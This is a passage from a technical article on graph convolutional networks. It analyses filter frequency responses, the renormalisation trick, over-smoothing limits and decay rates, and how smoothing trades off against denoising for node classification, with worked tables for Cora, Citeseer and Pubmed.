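a filter with the response 2 − λ, up to the factor θ. It doubles the smoothest component at every layer, so ten layers multiply that component by 1,024. Kipf and Welling warned of numerical instability and of exploding or vanishing gradients, and replaced the matrix with S̃, a step they called the renormalisation trick. The response is then 1 − λ̃, which is never larger than 1.

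The replacement changes the filter's shape as well as its scale. If every node has degree d, then I + D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2) is I + A/d, which weights a node as much as all its neighbours together, while S̃ is (I + A)/(d + 1), which weights it only as much as a single neighbour. The response of S̃ at the original frequency λ is 1 − λd/(d + 1). For d = 4 this falls from 1 at frequency 0 to −0.6 at frequency 2, whereas the response of I + A/d, 2 − λ, is never negative. The trick thus stopped the growth at low frequencies but allowed negative responses at high ones.

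Kipf and Welling trained two-layer networks with each of these filters, 100 times each, and reported the mean accuracy in per cent:

| Filter in each layer | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (features only) | 46.5 | 55.1 | 71.4 |
| Chebyshev, degree 3 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| Chebyshev, degree 2 | 69.6 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| 2 − λ | 69.3 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| 1 − λ (no self-loops) | 68.7 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
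| 1 − λ̃ (S̃) | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |

S̃ did best on all three networks, but it beat 2 − λ by at most 2.3 points, while dropping the graph altogether lowered the score by 7.6 to 26.4 points. Two layers are too few to show the effect of the growth that worried Kipf and Welling, because they multiply the smoothest component by only 4. The shape of the response matters more as the number of steps increases.

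### The responses side by side

The same method gives the response of any propagation matrix that is a function of a Laplacian, and K steps raise the response to the power K:

| Propagation matrix | Response of one step | Response of K steps | Value at frequency 0 | Value at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), averaging without self-loops | 1 − λ | (1 − λ)^K | 1 | −1 |
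| I + D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), the GCN before renormalisation | 2 − λ | (2 − λ)^K | 2 | 0 |
| S̃, the standard GCN | 1 − λ̃ | (1 − λ̃)^K | 1 | above −1 |
| ½(I + D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2)), the lazy average | 1 − λ/2 | (1 − λ/2)^K | 1 | 0 |
| e^(−tL), the heat kernel | e^(−tλ) | e^(−Ktλ) | 1 | e^(−2t) |

The last column gives the values for one step. The lazy average is named after a random walker who stays put half of the time. The heat kernel describes how node values would change if they were temperatures and heat flowed along the edges for a time t. It is not a polynomial, so a single application connects every pair of nodes in a component, though distant nodes hardly affect each other when t is small.

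*TWINS-GCN* (Chan, Petruso and Van De Ville, 2026) interprets the GCN layer as a first-order approximation of the heat kernel, with 1 − tλ replacing e^(−tλ). With t = 1, the approximation is close at low frequencies, giving 0.9 instead of 0.905 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1.5 it gives −0.5 instead of 0.223, so both its sign and magnitude are wrong.

On the four-node path, one step of each matrix multiplies the four components by these factors, from the lowest frequency to the highest:

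| Propagation matrix | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-loops | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Before renormalisation | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S̃ | 1 | 0.729 | 0.167 | −0.229 |
| Lazy average | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Heat kernel, t = 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.223 | 0.135 |

### How far the filters are low-pass

The lazy average and the heat kernel are low-pass filters in the strict sense, because their factors fall steadily with frequency and never go below zero. The same is true of 2 − λ, except that applying it repeatedly makes components with λ < 1 grow.

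S̃ fits the description only approximately, because its highest-frequency factor on the path, −0.229, is larger in absolute value than the third factor, 0.167. The highest-frequency component therefore shrinks more slowly than the third. For the signal (4, 0, 0, 0), it is smaller than the third component after one step (0.316 against 0.365) but larger after two (0.072 against 0.061). After ten steps, the fraction of its original size that remains is about 24 times the fraction that remains of the third. Both have almost vanished by then, while the second component still has 4% of its original size.

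The minus sign means that the component changes direction at each step. The eigenvector for the highest frequency has opposite signs on neighbouring nodes, and a node with two neighbours of the opposite sign takes their sign because they outweigh it.

Negative factors like this are the rule. Suppose that some component of a graph is not complete, meaning that at least two of its nodes have no edge between them. Then some node j has two neighbours, i and k, that are not neighbours of each other. Let y be 1 at i and k, −1 at j and 0 elsewhere, and let x = (D + I)^(1/2) y. From the definition of S̃,

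xᵀS̃x = yᵀ(A + I)y = 3 − 4 = −1,

where the 3 comes from the squares of the three values and the −4 from the two edges. Dividing xᵀS̃x by xᵀx gives a weighted mean of the eigenvalues of S̃, so at least one of them must be negative. Only when all components are complete graphs does S̃ have no negative eigenvalue, because then it takes the plain mean over each component and every factor is 0 or 1.

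On Cora, self-loops lower the largest eigenvalue to about 1.5, which shrinks the factor for that component from −1 to about 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The component now fades with repeated steps, but more slowly than any component with a frequency between 0.5 and 1.5. Because the factor is still negative, every odd power of S̃ flips the component's sign, contrary to Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the lower eigenvalue "eliminates the effect of negative coefficients". With K = 2 the factor is about 0.25 and the sign does not flip, as with any even number of steps.

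Without self-loops, a factor of −1 never fades. NT and Maehara compare the response 1 − λ to a band-stop filter, which removes the middle frequencies and keeps both ends. The path is bipartite, so it has a component at frequency 2. Starting from (4, 0, 0, 0), averaging without self-loops gives

(0, 2.83, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1.41, 0), (0, 2.12, 0, 1), (1.5, 0, 1.77, 0)

and so on. After every odd step the values are on nodes 2 and 4, and after every even step they are on nodes 1 and 3, so the signal never settles. Bipartite graphs do occur in practice. For one of their experiments, Kipf and Welling converted a knowledge graph called NELL into a bipartite graph with 9,891 nodes for entities and 55,864 for the relations between them. The self-loops in S̃ prevent this endless alternation there.

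### Is "frequency" the right word?

Some researchers think the Fourier vocabulary is misleading. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Spectral GNNs Rely Less on Graph Fourier Basis than Conceived*, doubt that Laplacian eigenvectors keep the meaning that waves have in Fourier analysis. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Spectral GNNs Are Neither Spectral Nor Superior for Node Classification*, go further and ask researchers to stop developing spectral networks (those designed as filters on eigenvalues) for node classification. Both papers are mainly about network design, but some of their arguments, if correct, would also undermine the low-pass explanation of over-smoothing.

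One argument that the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian are not a true Fourier basis comes from Jiang and colleagues, and it concerns translation. A wave moved along a line keeps its frequency, which is why Fourier analysis works so well for sound, but moving a signal "three nodes to the right" makes no sense on a general graph. This premise is correct but not new. Shuman and colleagues stated it in 2012, with an exception for very regular graphs such as rings, and Defferrard and colleagues gave it as their reason for defining convolution through eigenvectors.

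On a pixel grid that wraps around at the borders, the two-dimensional Fourier waves are eigenvectors of the Laplacian that links neighbouring pixels. Images are therefore a poor example for Jiang and colleagues, who use them to argue that taking this Laplacian's eigenvectors is different from using the standard two-dimensional Fourier transform. The difference appears on irregular graphs, where a frequency of 0.5 does not correspond to any wavelength or direction.

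Over-smoothing does not depend on wavelengths or directions. S̃ and L̃ have the same eigenvectors, so

S̃x = the sum over i of (1 − λ̃_i)(u_iᵀx) u_i

holds exactly, whatever one calls the u_i. The meaning of "low frequency" in this setting comes from the edge formula for eigenvalues, by which a small λ̃ means a small change across edges, and that formula does not involve translation either.

A related complaint is that eigenvectors are unstable. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, adding or removing one edge can change their eigenvectors drastically, although it should hardly affect which class a paper belongs to. This is a problem for methods that use the eigenvectors as network input, but much less so for filters. When an eigenvalue repeats, as 1.5 does for the triangle, any perpendicular pair of signals from its eigenspace can serve as eigenvectors, and a filter multiplies them all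 by the same number. When two eigenvalues are only close, a smooth response gives them nearly the same factor, so rotating their eigenvectors among themselves has little effect on the output. A new edge between two nodes changes S̃ only in those nodes' rows and columns.

Jiang and colleagues also dispute the argument for low-pass filtering that Wu and colleagues based on their theorem about self-loops and the largest eigenvalue. Jiang and colleagues object that a statement about eigenvalues does not establish how the propagation matrix scales each component. This is true of the theorem alone, but Wu and colleagues state the scaling just before it: since S̃ = I − L̃, the component at frequency λ̃ is multiplied by 1 − λ̃. Together, the theorem and this formula imply that the factor is 1 at frequency 0 and less than 1 in absolute value at every other frequency. They do not imply that its absolute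 value always falls as frequency rises, and on the path it does not.

Jiang and colleagues suggest an alternative, which is to look at the sequence of features X, SX, S²X, …, treating the number of hops as time. Adding each entry to the one before it is a standard low-pass filter for signals in time, and they identify the GCN step with the first such sum, (I + S)X. If S is D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), then (I + S)u = (2 − λ)u for each eigenvector u, which is the same response as in Kipf and Welling's derivation. This sum describes the GCN before renormalisation, whereas the standard GCN multiplies by S̃ alone.

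Another objection, from Jiang and colleagues, is that it is wrong to describe polynomial filters as approximations, because on a given graph they can be exact. If all n eigenvalues of a graph are different, then for any choice of n factors, exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1 takes those values at the eigenvalues. They add that an exact fit gives no special role to low degrees, although low degrees work best in experiments.

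A polynomial filter can scale each eigenvector of L independently only when the eigenvalues are all different, and many graphs have repeated ones. If two nodes share their only neighbour, the signal that is 1 on one of them, −1 on the other and 0 elsewhere is an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue 1. A star with 19 leaves has this eigenvalue 18 times. Its only other eigenvalues are 0 and 2, so every polynomial filter on it is equivalent to one of degree 2. Wang and Zhang (2022) show in *How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks* that spectral networks can produce any output signal, even without nonlinearities, if L has no repeated eigenvalues and the input features contain some of every frequency.

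An exact fit is also rarely useful. On Cora it could take a polynomial of degree 2,707, and Chan and colleagues point out that such polynomials are specific to one graph and ill-conditioned, so small errors in the input cause large errors in the result. Suppose the desired factors are 0 at frequency 0.50 and 1 at frequency 0.51. The polynomial must climb by 1 over a distance of 0.01, so a small change in the graph that moves an eigenvalue across that gap completely changes the result. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that the limits on expressive filters protect stability and generalisation, which would also help explain why low degrees do better in practice. These problems do not affect repeated averaging, because S̃^K is a polynomial of degree K whose coefficients are fixed rather than fitted.

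Jiang and colleagues argue that the GCN is not a first-order Chebyshev filter, because its coefficients are 2 and −1 and a first-order Chebyshev polynomial would have 1 and 1. But ChebNet learns the coefficients of its Chebyshev polynomials, and setting them to θ_0 = 1 and θ_1 = −1 gives 1 − (λ − 1) = 2 − λ. The derivation from ChebNet is sound up to this point, but the renormalisation trick does not follow from it. In general, S̃ is not a polynomial in L, because the two matrices have different eigenvectors unless all nodes have the same degree.

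### Spectral and spatial designs

A polynomial filter is also a form of message passing. Each multiplication by a Laplacian sends values one step along the edges, so one can describe the same layer spectrally, by its frequency response, or spatially, by what each node collects from its neighbours. Balcilar and colleagues made this connection in 2021, and Jiang and colleagues use it to argue that message passing explains the success of spectral networks.

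Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, point out that Balcilar and colleagues had defined spatial networks in a way that already gave those networks access to spectral information. They also note that most other results showed only that message passing can imitate certain spectral networks. They prove that spectral and message-passing networks built from linear filters can tell apart exactly the same pairs of graphs, provided that message passing can itself compute the matrix behind the filters.

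Neither message passing nor a spectral filter can distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if every node has the same features. Message passing fails because every node in both graphs has two neighbours that look exactly like itself. A spectral filter p fails because a constant signal on either graph contains only frequency 0, so the filter multiplies it by p(0) in both cases. The spectra of the two graphs do differ, since the eigenvalue 0 occurs once for the ring and twice for the triangles, but this difference does not affect the filter's output.

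Vasileiou and colleagues also show that the equivalence has limits. If the eigenvalues can grow without bound from graph to graph, neither polynomials nor message passing can approximate every continuous response. The normalised Laplacian avoids this problem because its eigenvalues stay between 0 and 2. For linear filters, then, choosing between the two descriptions is mostly a matter of convenience. Vasileiou and colleagues prefer message passing for questions about discrete structure and the spectral description for smoothing and bottlenecks, where the response gives directly the rate at which each component fades.

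### Directed graphs

This analysis depends on the propagation matrix being symmetric. A directed graph can have an edge from i to j without one from j to i, so its adjacency matrix is generally not symmetric. The matrix's eigenvalues can be complex, and its eigenvectors may not be perpendicular or may be too few to represent every signal.

A directed path of three nodes shows the difficulty. At each step, every node takes the value of the node before it, and the first node gets 0. The signal (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0, 0). The matrix for this step has only the eigenvalue 0 and, up to scaling, only the eigenvector (0, 0, 1). One eigenvector cannot make up every signal, so there is no graph Fourier transform. The eigenvalue is also misleading about how fast signals vanish, because a symmetric matrix whose only eigenvalue is 0 would erase every signal in one step,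 while this one can take three.

If the row closes into a ring, the signal never fades, because each step only moves it one place round the ring. The eigenvalues are complex numbers of magnitude 1, and the eigenvectors are the waves of the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. If each node instead takes the mean of its own value and the previous node's, every wave except the constant one fades. On a ring of three nodes, those waves halve in size at each step.

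Researchers have tried several ways to restore real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors for directed graphs. MagNet does so by making the adjacency matrix symmetric, then recording edge directions as complex phases. Jiang and colleagues attribute its good results to a coding error, an extra subtraction of the identity matrix. But ChebNet's rescaling, 2L/λ_max − I, becomes L − I when λ_max = 2, so this subtraction looks like part of the standard method. Jiang and colleagues' case against HoloNet, a later directed network, seems stronger because they found that its code propagates over only one hop where the design calls for several.

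Chan and colleagues consider splitting a directed Laplacian into a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part, whose eigenvalues are purely imaginary. They prove that these parts commute with the Laplacian only if it is normal, meaning that it commutes with its own transpose, which directed Laplacians usually do not. When the parts don't commute with the Laplacian, a filter built from them has no single response at each frequency of the original matrix. Their method instead keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with its complex conjugate. This gives one part that damps signals and another that moves them along the edges without exponential fading. The method requires a matrix decomposition that takes on the order of n³ operations, the kind of computation that polynomial filters were meant to avoid.

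Most experiments on over-smoothing avoid these problems by ignoring edge direction. Cora's citations go from one paper to another, but Kipf and Welling treated them as undirected, which made the adjacency matrix symmetric.

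## What survives repeated averaging

Since each averaging step multiplies the component of a signal x along the eigenvector u_i of L̃ by 1 − λ̃_i, K steps give

S̃^K x = the sum over i of (1 − λ̃_i)^K (u_iᵀx) u_i.

The components never mix, so one can follow each of them separately.

### The limit

The self-loops keep every factor 1 − λ̃_i above −1, and no factor exceeds 1. A factor equals 1 only at frequency 0, which occurs once for each connected component. The powers of all the other factors tend to zero.

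In a connected graph, then, only one term remains. Its eigenvector has the value √(d_i + 1) at node i, up to scaling, and working out the scale gives

(S̃^K x)_i → c √(d_i + 1),

where c = (the sum over nodes j of √(d_j + 1) x_j) / (the sum over nodes j of (d_j + 1)).

In a graph with several components, each component has its own c, with both sums taken over that component's nodes. A feature matrix has one c for each column in each component.

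Li and colleagues proved this limit theorem. Their text correctly describes values proportional to the square root of the degree, which would need D^(1/2), but their formula for the limit contains D^(−1/2). If the formula were right, averaging would leave the signal (0.71, 0.58, 0.58, 0.71) on the four-node path unchanged, but one step turns it into (0.59, 0.67, 0.67, 0.59). Roth restates the theorem with the same wrong exponent, although the proof below it ends with the correct one.

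The random-walk average, (D + I)^(−1)(A + I), replaces each value with the plain mean over the node and its neighbours. As Karol (2026), in *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices*, points out, it has the same eigenvalues as S̃, so its components fade at the same speed. Its limit is different, because every node in a component ends up with the same value, namely

(the sum over j of (d_j + 1) x_j) / (the sum over j of (d_j + 1)).

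Liu, Gao and Ji (2020) prove this limit in *Towards Deeper Graph Neural Networks* using random walks. In the long run, a walker on a connected graph with self-loops is at node j with probability proportional to d_j + 1, wherever it started. These probabilities are the weights in the mean.

Starting from (4, 0, 0, 0) on the path, the two averages give:

| Steps | S̃ | Random-walk average |
|---|---|---|
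| 1 | (2, 1.63, 0, 0) | (2, 1.33, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1.67, 1.36, 0.54, 0) | (1.67, 1.11, 0.44, 0) |
| 4 | (1.23, 1.22, 0.74, 0.37) | (1.23, 0.99, 0.60, 0.37) |
| 8 | (0.92, 1.05, 0.91, 0.68) | (0.92, 0.86, 0.74, 0.68) |
| Limit | (0.80, 0.98, 0.98, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80) |

After eight steps, the component with the factor 0.729 still has 8% of its original size, which is why node 1 still has a larger value than node 4. The other two fading components have less than 0.001% of theirs. In the limit of repeated averaging with S̃, the two end nodes have equal values, which differ from those of the middle nodes only because the end nodes have fewer neighbours.

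### What the limit still contains

A node's limiting features depend on its component, its degree and one weighted sum per feature. Only the sums retain anything from the input, since the component and the degree come from the graph. Cora's feature matrix has about 3.9 million entries. If the network were connected, averaging forever would reduce them to 1,433 numbers, one for each word, and every column would be a multiple of the same vector. Roth calls the approach to such a matrix rank collapse, and treats over-smoothing as the special case in which the common vector is the smooth one.

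Each sum gives more weight to nodes with more neighbours. If the 4 on the path starts at node 2 instead of node 1, the random-walk average settles at 1.2 everywhere instead of 0.8. But many other starting signals lead to the same limit, so we can't tell from the limit where the 4 started.

Oono and Suzuki (2019) note in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* that a classifier cannot separate two nodes in the same component with the same degree, because their representations become identical. In the limit, SGC assigns the same class to every node in a component, even when their degrees differ. Its class scores for node i are √(d_i + 1) times a set of numbers that the whole component shares, and multiplying scores by a positive number does not change which one is largest. The degree affects only the confidence of the prediction, which is higher for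 nodes with many neighbours.

### The order in which the rest disappears

How fast a component fades depends on |1 − λ̃|, so components with λ̃ close to 1, which are sharp local differences, fade fastest. If two linked papers have exactly the same other neighbours, both average the same set of values with the same weights, and a single step makes them identical. If two papers instead have only one link each, to the same third paper, the difference between them halves at every step, leaving about 0.1% after ten.

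Differences between large groups take much longer to fade. In the earlier example of two complete ten-node graphs joined by a single edge, the 20 factors of S̃ with self-loops are 1, 0.983, 0.082, −0.083 and sixteen zeros. The zeros belong to differences among the nine nodes in each group that have no link to the other group, and one step erases these. After two steps, the components at 0.082 and −0.083 are below 1% of their original size. The contrast between the groups, with factor 0.983, still has 97% of its size after two steps and 84% after ten, and takes 41 steps to halve.

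Neighbourhood averaging therefore evens out differences within each group first, and differences between groups only much later. *Spectral Purification in Reversible Markov Chains* (Wang, 2026) studies the same separation of time scales for random walks of this type. Once the constant part is removed, the remainder shrinks at a rate that depends on the largest factor below 1. The slowest-decaying component comes to dominate the remainder at a rate that depends on the ratio of the next-largest factor to that one, and this can happen long before the remainder becomes small.

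This also happens on the path, even though it has no groups. With the smooth part of (4, 0, 0, 0) removed, the slowest-decaying component accounts for 48% of the squared length of the rest. Its share rises to 93% after one step and 99.5% after two, when the component still has 53% of its original size. From then on, the signal is almost exactly the limit plus a shrinking multiple of one eigenvector.

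### Half-lives

A component falls to a fraction ε of its original size after

K = ln ε / ln |1 − λ̃|

steps. With ε = 1/2 this gives its half-life, which for a small λ̃ is roughly 0.69/λ̃. Sun (2022), in *Over-smoothing Effect of Graph Convolutional Networks*, gives a similar formula for a network's distance from the smooth subspace, in which the largest singular value of the weights multiplies the factor.

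Oono and Suzuki's theorem about networks with weights and ReLU uses the inverse of the largest factor below 1 in absolute value. For Cora, they report an inverse of about 1.00362, so the factor is about 0.9964 and the slowest-decaying component halves in ln 2 / ln 1.00362, or about 192 layers. They considered Cora too sparse for a useful test of their theorem, so they added random edges until the inverse rose to 1.11. In this denser network, the slowest-decaying component halves in about 7 layers.

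| Graph | Slowest factor | Half-life in steps | Steps to reach 1% | Left after 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with 19 leaves | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 0.4% |
| Four-node path | 0.729 | 2.2 | 15 | 8% |
| Cora with random edges added | 0.901 | 6.6 | 44 | 43% |
| Two complete graphs of ten, one edge between them | 0.983 | 41 | 272 | 87% |
| Cora | 0.9964 | 192 | 1,270 | 97% |

Bottlenecks slow averaging down, as Cheeger's inequality implies. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow smoothing of citation networks to their sparse connections, and Oono and Suzuki also stress density, but density is not quite the right quantity. The star and the pair of complete graphs each have 20 nodes, and the star has only 19 edges while the pair has 91, yet the star's slowest component halves 41 times as fast. Adding random edges to Cora speeds up averaging because many of them cross the bottlenecks.

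Results about the Dirichlet energy require some care here. The energy contains the squares of the components, so it halves in half as many steps. Guan and Shi (2025), in *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy*, prove that one averaging step multiplies it by at most

1 − (2 − λ̃_max) λ̃_min,

where λ̃_max is the largest eigenvalue and λ̃_min the smallest positive one. They call the bound sharp, but their example for it is a bipartite graph without self-loops, on which the energy does not fall at all. On the four-node path, the bound is 0.79, while the slowest component's energy really shrinks by a factor of 0.53. For Cora, with a largest eigenvalue of about 1.5, the bound allows the energy to take some 380 steps to halve, four times as long as the 96 steps that the slowest component needs.

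### Why the slow rate is a puzzle

These half-lives make it unlikely that averaging alone ruins networks of moderate depth. In experiments by Kormann and colleagues, a GCN with eight layers was less than half as accurate on Cora as one with two. But eight averaging steps leave 97% of the slowest component and at least a tenth of every component with λ̃ below 0.25.

This is not conclusive, because 192 layers is the half-life of one component out of more than two thousand. That component could belong to a small cluster of papers at the edge of the network, and its survival would then do little to keep the other papers distinct. The components that decay faster might also carry the differences between classes, a question the next section takes up.

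Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test. They first transformed each paper's features with an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph, then averaged the result k times with S̃ and applied a softmax. This model averages as often as a k-layer GCN, but its number of weight matrices doesn't grow with k. On Cora, its accuracy began to fall only at around 75 steps, whereas that of ordinary GCNs fell sharply from three layers on. After 75 steps, a component keeps at least a tenth of its size only if λ̃ is below about 0.03, so very smooth components must be enough to classify most of the papers. The neural network was trained together with the averaging, so it could learn to produce features that survive. The experiment therefore shows that good classification is possible after dozens of averaging steps, but not that averaging does no harm to the raw features.

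Park and colleagues isolated the averaging differently, by removing parts of a GCN in turn and measuring how similar the nodes became over 128 layers. They used Cora and Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages. With averaging alone, the differences between nodes declined only mildly. For Cora this agrees with the eigenvalue, since the slowest-decaying component still has 63% of its size after 128 steps. The differences collapsed quickly in the full GCN, and almost as quickly with the weights and ReLU but no averaging.

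### Small differences and lost information

Shrinking a component to 1% of its size does not necessarily destroy its information. If none of the factors is zero, S̃^K has an inverse, so in exact arithmetic one can recover the input from the output at any finite depth, though not from the limit. On the four-node path, all four factors are non-zero, so one can recover the starting signal (4, 0, 0, 0) from the exact node values even after a thousand steps.

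When the values are not exact, some components can no longer be recovered accurately. After eight steps, the path's values rounded to two decimals are (0.92, 1.05, 0.91, 0.68). Dividing the remaining amount of the slowest-decaying component by 0.0795 gives 2.47, the correct original amount. Recovering the component with the factor 1/6 requires multiplying by 6^8, or about 1.7 million, which also multiplies the rounding error and gives about −307 instead of 2.19. Noise added to the features after the averaging would have a similar effect.

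Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. At that precision, the 1/6 component is lost to rounding error after about ten steps, while Cora's slowest-decaying component would last about 4,600 steps.

Some information disappears in the first step. Two linked nodes with the same other neighbours have identical features after one step, because the factor for the difference between them is exactly zero, and no later layer can tell them apart by their features. In the graph of two complete groups, sixteen of the twenty components have a factor of zero, but those sixteen carry no information about which group a node is in.

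Rescaling can bring back components that have merely shrunk, but the smooth part must be removed first, because it would otherwise grow just as much. Wang shows that what remains, divided by its own length, converges to the slowest-fading eigenvector, up to its sign, unless the input contained none of it or another component fades equally slowly. Roth also divides the features by their overall size, which distinguishes one component coming to dominate from norm collapse, where everything shrinks together. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) similarly defines over-smoothing by the decay of differences between nodes, regardless of the features' absolute size.

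Averaging alone does not make the feature norms collapse on Cora. Its word features are never negative, so c is positive for every word that appears in a component, and the columns for those words settle at a non-zero limit.

Clustering methods exploit the slow components by repeatedly multiplying a random signal by an averaging matrix, a procedure known as power iteration, and stopping before it converges. *Spectral Partitioning with Blends of Eigenvectors* (2015) reports a test on a graph made up of complete groups, with the smooth part subtracted at each step. Progress towards the single slowest eigenvector stalled after three steps, but the part of the signal irrelevant to the groups kept shrinking quickly. In theory, five steps would be enough to identify every group. *Understanding the Message Passing in Graph Neural Networks via Power Iteration Clustering* (2020) uses this procedure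 to explain why graph networks are good at finding communities.

A linear classifier such as SGC can do the same kind of rescaling through its weights. In a connected graph, the smooth part of the features at node i is √(d_i + 1) times a row vector containing the c of each feature. Any column of weights orthogonal to this row cancels the smooth part at every node, and larger weights can then make up for the shrinkage of the remaining components. After 75 steps on Cora, making up for the shrinkage of the slowest component takes weights only about 1.3 times as large. On the version with added edges, the weights would have to be about 2,500 times as large, which ordinary training is unlikely to reach because it penalizes large weights.

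## When smoothing helps classification, and for how many layers

Averaging removes the components with λ̃ near 1 within a step or two and leaves those with λ̃ near 0 almost intact. Whether this helps a classifier depends on which components carry the class information.

### The class signal and the noise

Take a graph with two classes, and let f be 1 on one class and −1 on the other. In the edge formula for frequencies, an edge inside a class contributes 0 and an edge between the classes contributes 4. The denominator, the sum of d_i f_i², is just the sum of the degrees, or twice the number of edges. The class signal therefore has the frequency

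2 × (the fraction of edges that join different classes).

If a quarter of the edges cross between classes, the class signal's frequency is 0.5. The class signal is rarely an exact eigenvector, so this is a weighted mean of the frequencies it contains. The mean is lower in more homophilous graphs.

Unlike a smooth class signal, independent noise has the same expected strength at every frequency. If each node's value contains an independent random error with variance σ², the component of this noise along any eigenvector u_i of length 1 also has variance σ². K averaging steps multiply this variance at frequency λ̃ by (1 − λ̃)^(2K), which is small for most of the spectrum. This low-pass filter therefore removes most of the noise but only a little of a smooth class signal.

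NT and Maehara explicitly assumed that the input features consist of low-frequency true features, which contain enough information for the task, plus noise. They tested this assumption on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed by computing the eigenvectors of L̃ and rebuilding the feature matrix from only its k lowest-frequency components. They then trained a two-layer perceptron, a neural network that does not use the graph, on the rebuilt features.

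On all three networks, accuracy tended to peak within the lowest 20% of the spectrum. For Cora this is about 540 of the 2,708 components, and adding higher ones lowered accuracy. When NT and Maehara added artificial noise to the features, the results from the lowest frequencies changed little. High frequencies reduced accuracy less on Citeseer and Pubmed than on Cora, but with artificial noise added, their curves looked like Cora's original one. NT and Maehara took this to mean that Cora's features are noisier to begin with, which would also explain why graph networks beat the plain perceptron by the widest margin there.

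In this experiment on Cora, a classifier does at least as well without most of the components that averaging removes quickly, so those components are largely unnecessary for telling the classes apart. This agrees with the finding by Liu and colleagues that accuracy holds up for dozens of averaging steps.

### A bound on the error

The same assumption leads to a bound on how far the averaged features are from the true ones. Let X̄ be the true features, with no frequency above a small number ε, let Z be the noise, and let P be the random-walk average with self-loops. NT and Maehara prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between X̄ and P^K(X̄ + Z) is at most

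√(Kε) × (the size of X̄) + a constant × √(log(1/δ) R(2K)) × (the expected size of Z).

The first term is the bias, the distortion that averaging causes in the true features, and it grows with K. The second is the variance, which comes from the remaining noise. R(2K) is the probability that a random walker starting at a random node is back there after 2K steps. It equals the mean of (1 − λ̃)^(2K) over all frequencies, which is the fraction of the noise variance that remains after K averaging steps. For small K, R(2K) typically falls by a factor of about the degree with each averaging step, so the best K grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the noise level to ε.

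The theorem's bias term overstates how much averaging shrinks smooth features. A component at frequency ε keeps (1 − ε)^K of its size after K steps, so it loses at most Kε, which is smaller than the bound's √(Kε) whenever Kε is below 1. With ε = 0.01 and two steps, the bound allows a loss of 14%, but the actual loss is at most 2%.

### Denoising does not bend the decision boundary

If averaging only removes noise, a network can do all the averaging first and then apply an ordinary classifier. NT and Maehara built such a model, the graph filter neural network (gfNN), which averages the features and then passes them to a two-layer perceptron. SGC is the same except that it uses a linear classifier. The perceptron matters when the classes are not linearly separable, even in noise-free features.

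To show this they sampled 4,000 points from two concentric circles, one circle per class, and linked each point to its five nearest neighbours. Each node's features were its two coordinates, and 80 nodes had labels for training. The mean accuracies over five random splits, in per cent, were:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Two circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGC (two steps, linear classifier) | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.4 | 54.5 |
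| GCN | 80.0 | 69.6 | 79.3 | 83.9 |
| gfNN (two steps, perceptron) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 81.2 | 84.6 |

On the circles, SGC was barely better than guessing. Averaging moves each point towards its neighbours, which lie mostly on the same circle, so the points still form circles that no line can separate. The two models with a nonlinearity did equally well. On the citation networks SGC was only 1 to 4 points behind, and NT and Maehara concluded that the feature spaces of these benchmarks are simple. A good SGC score on Cora is therefore weak evidence that linear models suffice elsewhere.

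They also added noise to the citation features, and the GCN, the perceptron and logistic regression lost more accuracy than gfNN and SGC. Their explanation is that a GCN's first weight matrix receives features that have been averaged only once, so it can overfit to the remaining noise.

### A model with two classes

Calculating the best number of smoothing steps requires a model of both the graph and the features. The usual choice is the contextual stochastic block model, which has N nodes in two classes of equal size. Each pair of nodes independently shares an edge with probability p if they are in the same class and a smaller probability q if they are not. Each node has a feature drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² and mean μ₁ or μ₂, depending on its class.

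Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, used this model to separate two effects of averaging. Mixing pulls the two class means together, and denoising shrinks the spread within each class. They studied the random-walk average without self-loops, D^(−1)A, followed by a linear classifier.

Mixing is simple to calculate. On average, a fraction p/(p + q) of a node's neighbours belong to its own class, so one step replaces μ₁ with (pμ₁ + qμ₂)/(p + q), and likewise for μ₂. The gap between the means shrinks at each step by the factor

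r = (p − q)/(p + q).

The value r is the frequency response at the class signal's frequency. The fraction of edges between classes is q/(p + q), so the class signal has frequency 2q/(p + q), and r = 1 − 2q/(p + q).

Denoising depends on how many nodes contribute to an average. After n steps, a node's value is a weighted mean of the original features, and its noise variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that each step at first divides this variance by roughly the degree, but that it can never fall below σ²/N, the smallest variance a weighted mean of N independent values can have.

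They combine the two effects in a z-score, which is half the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The best classifier that uses only a node's own averaged value puts its threshold halfway between the means and has accuracy Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With m independent features of equal quality, z is multiplied by √m at every depth, so adding such features raises the accuracy without changing the best depth.

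### A worked example

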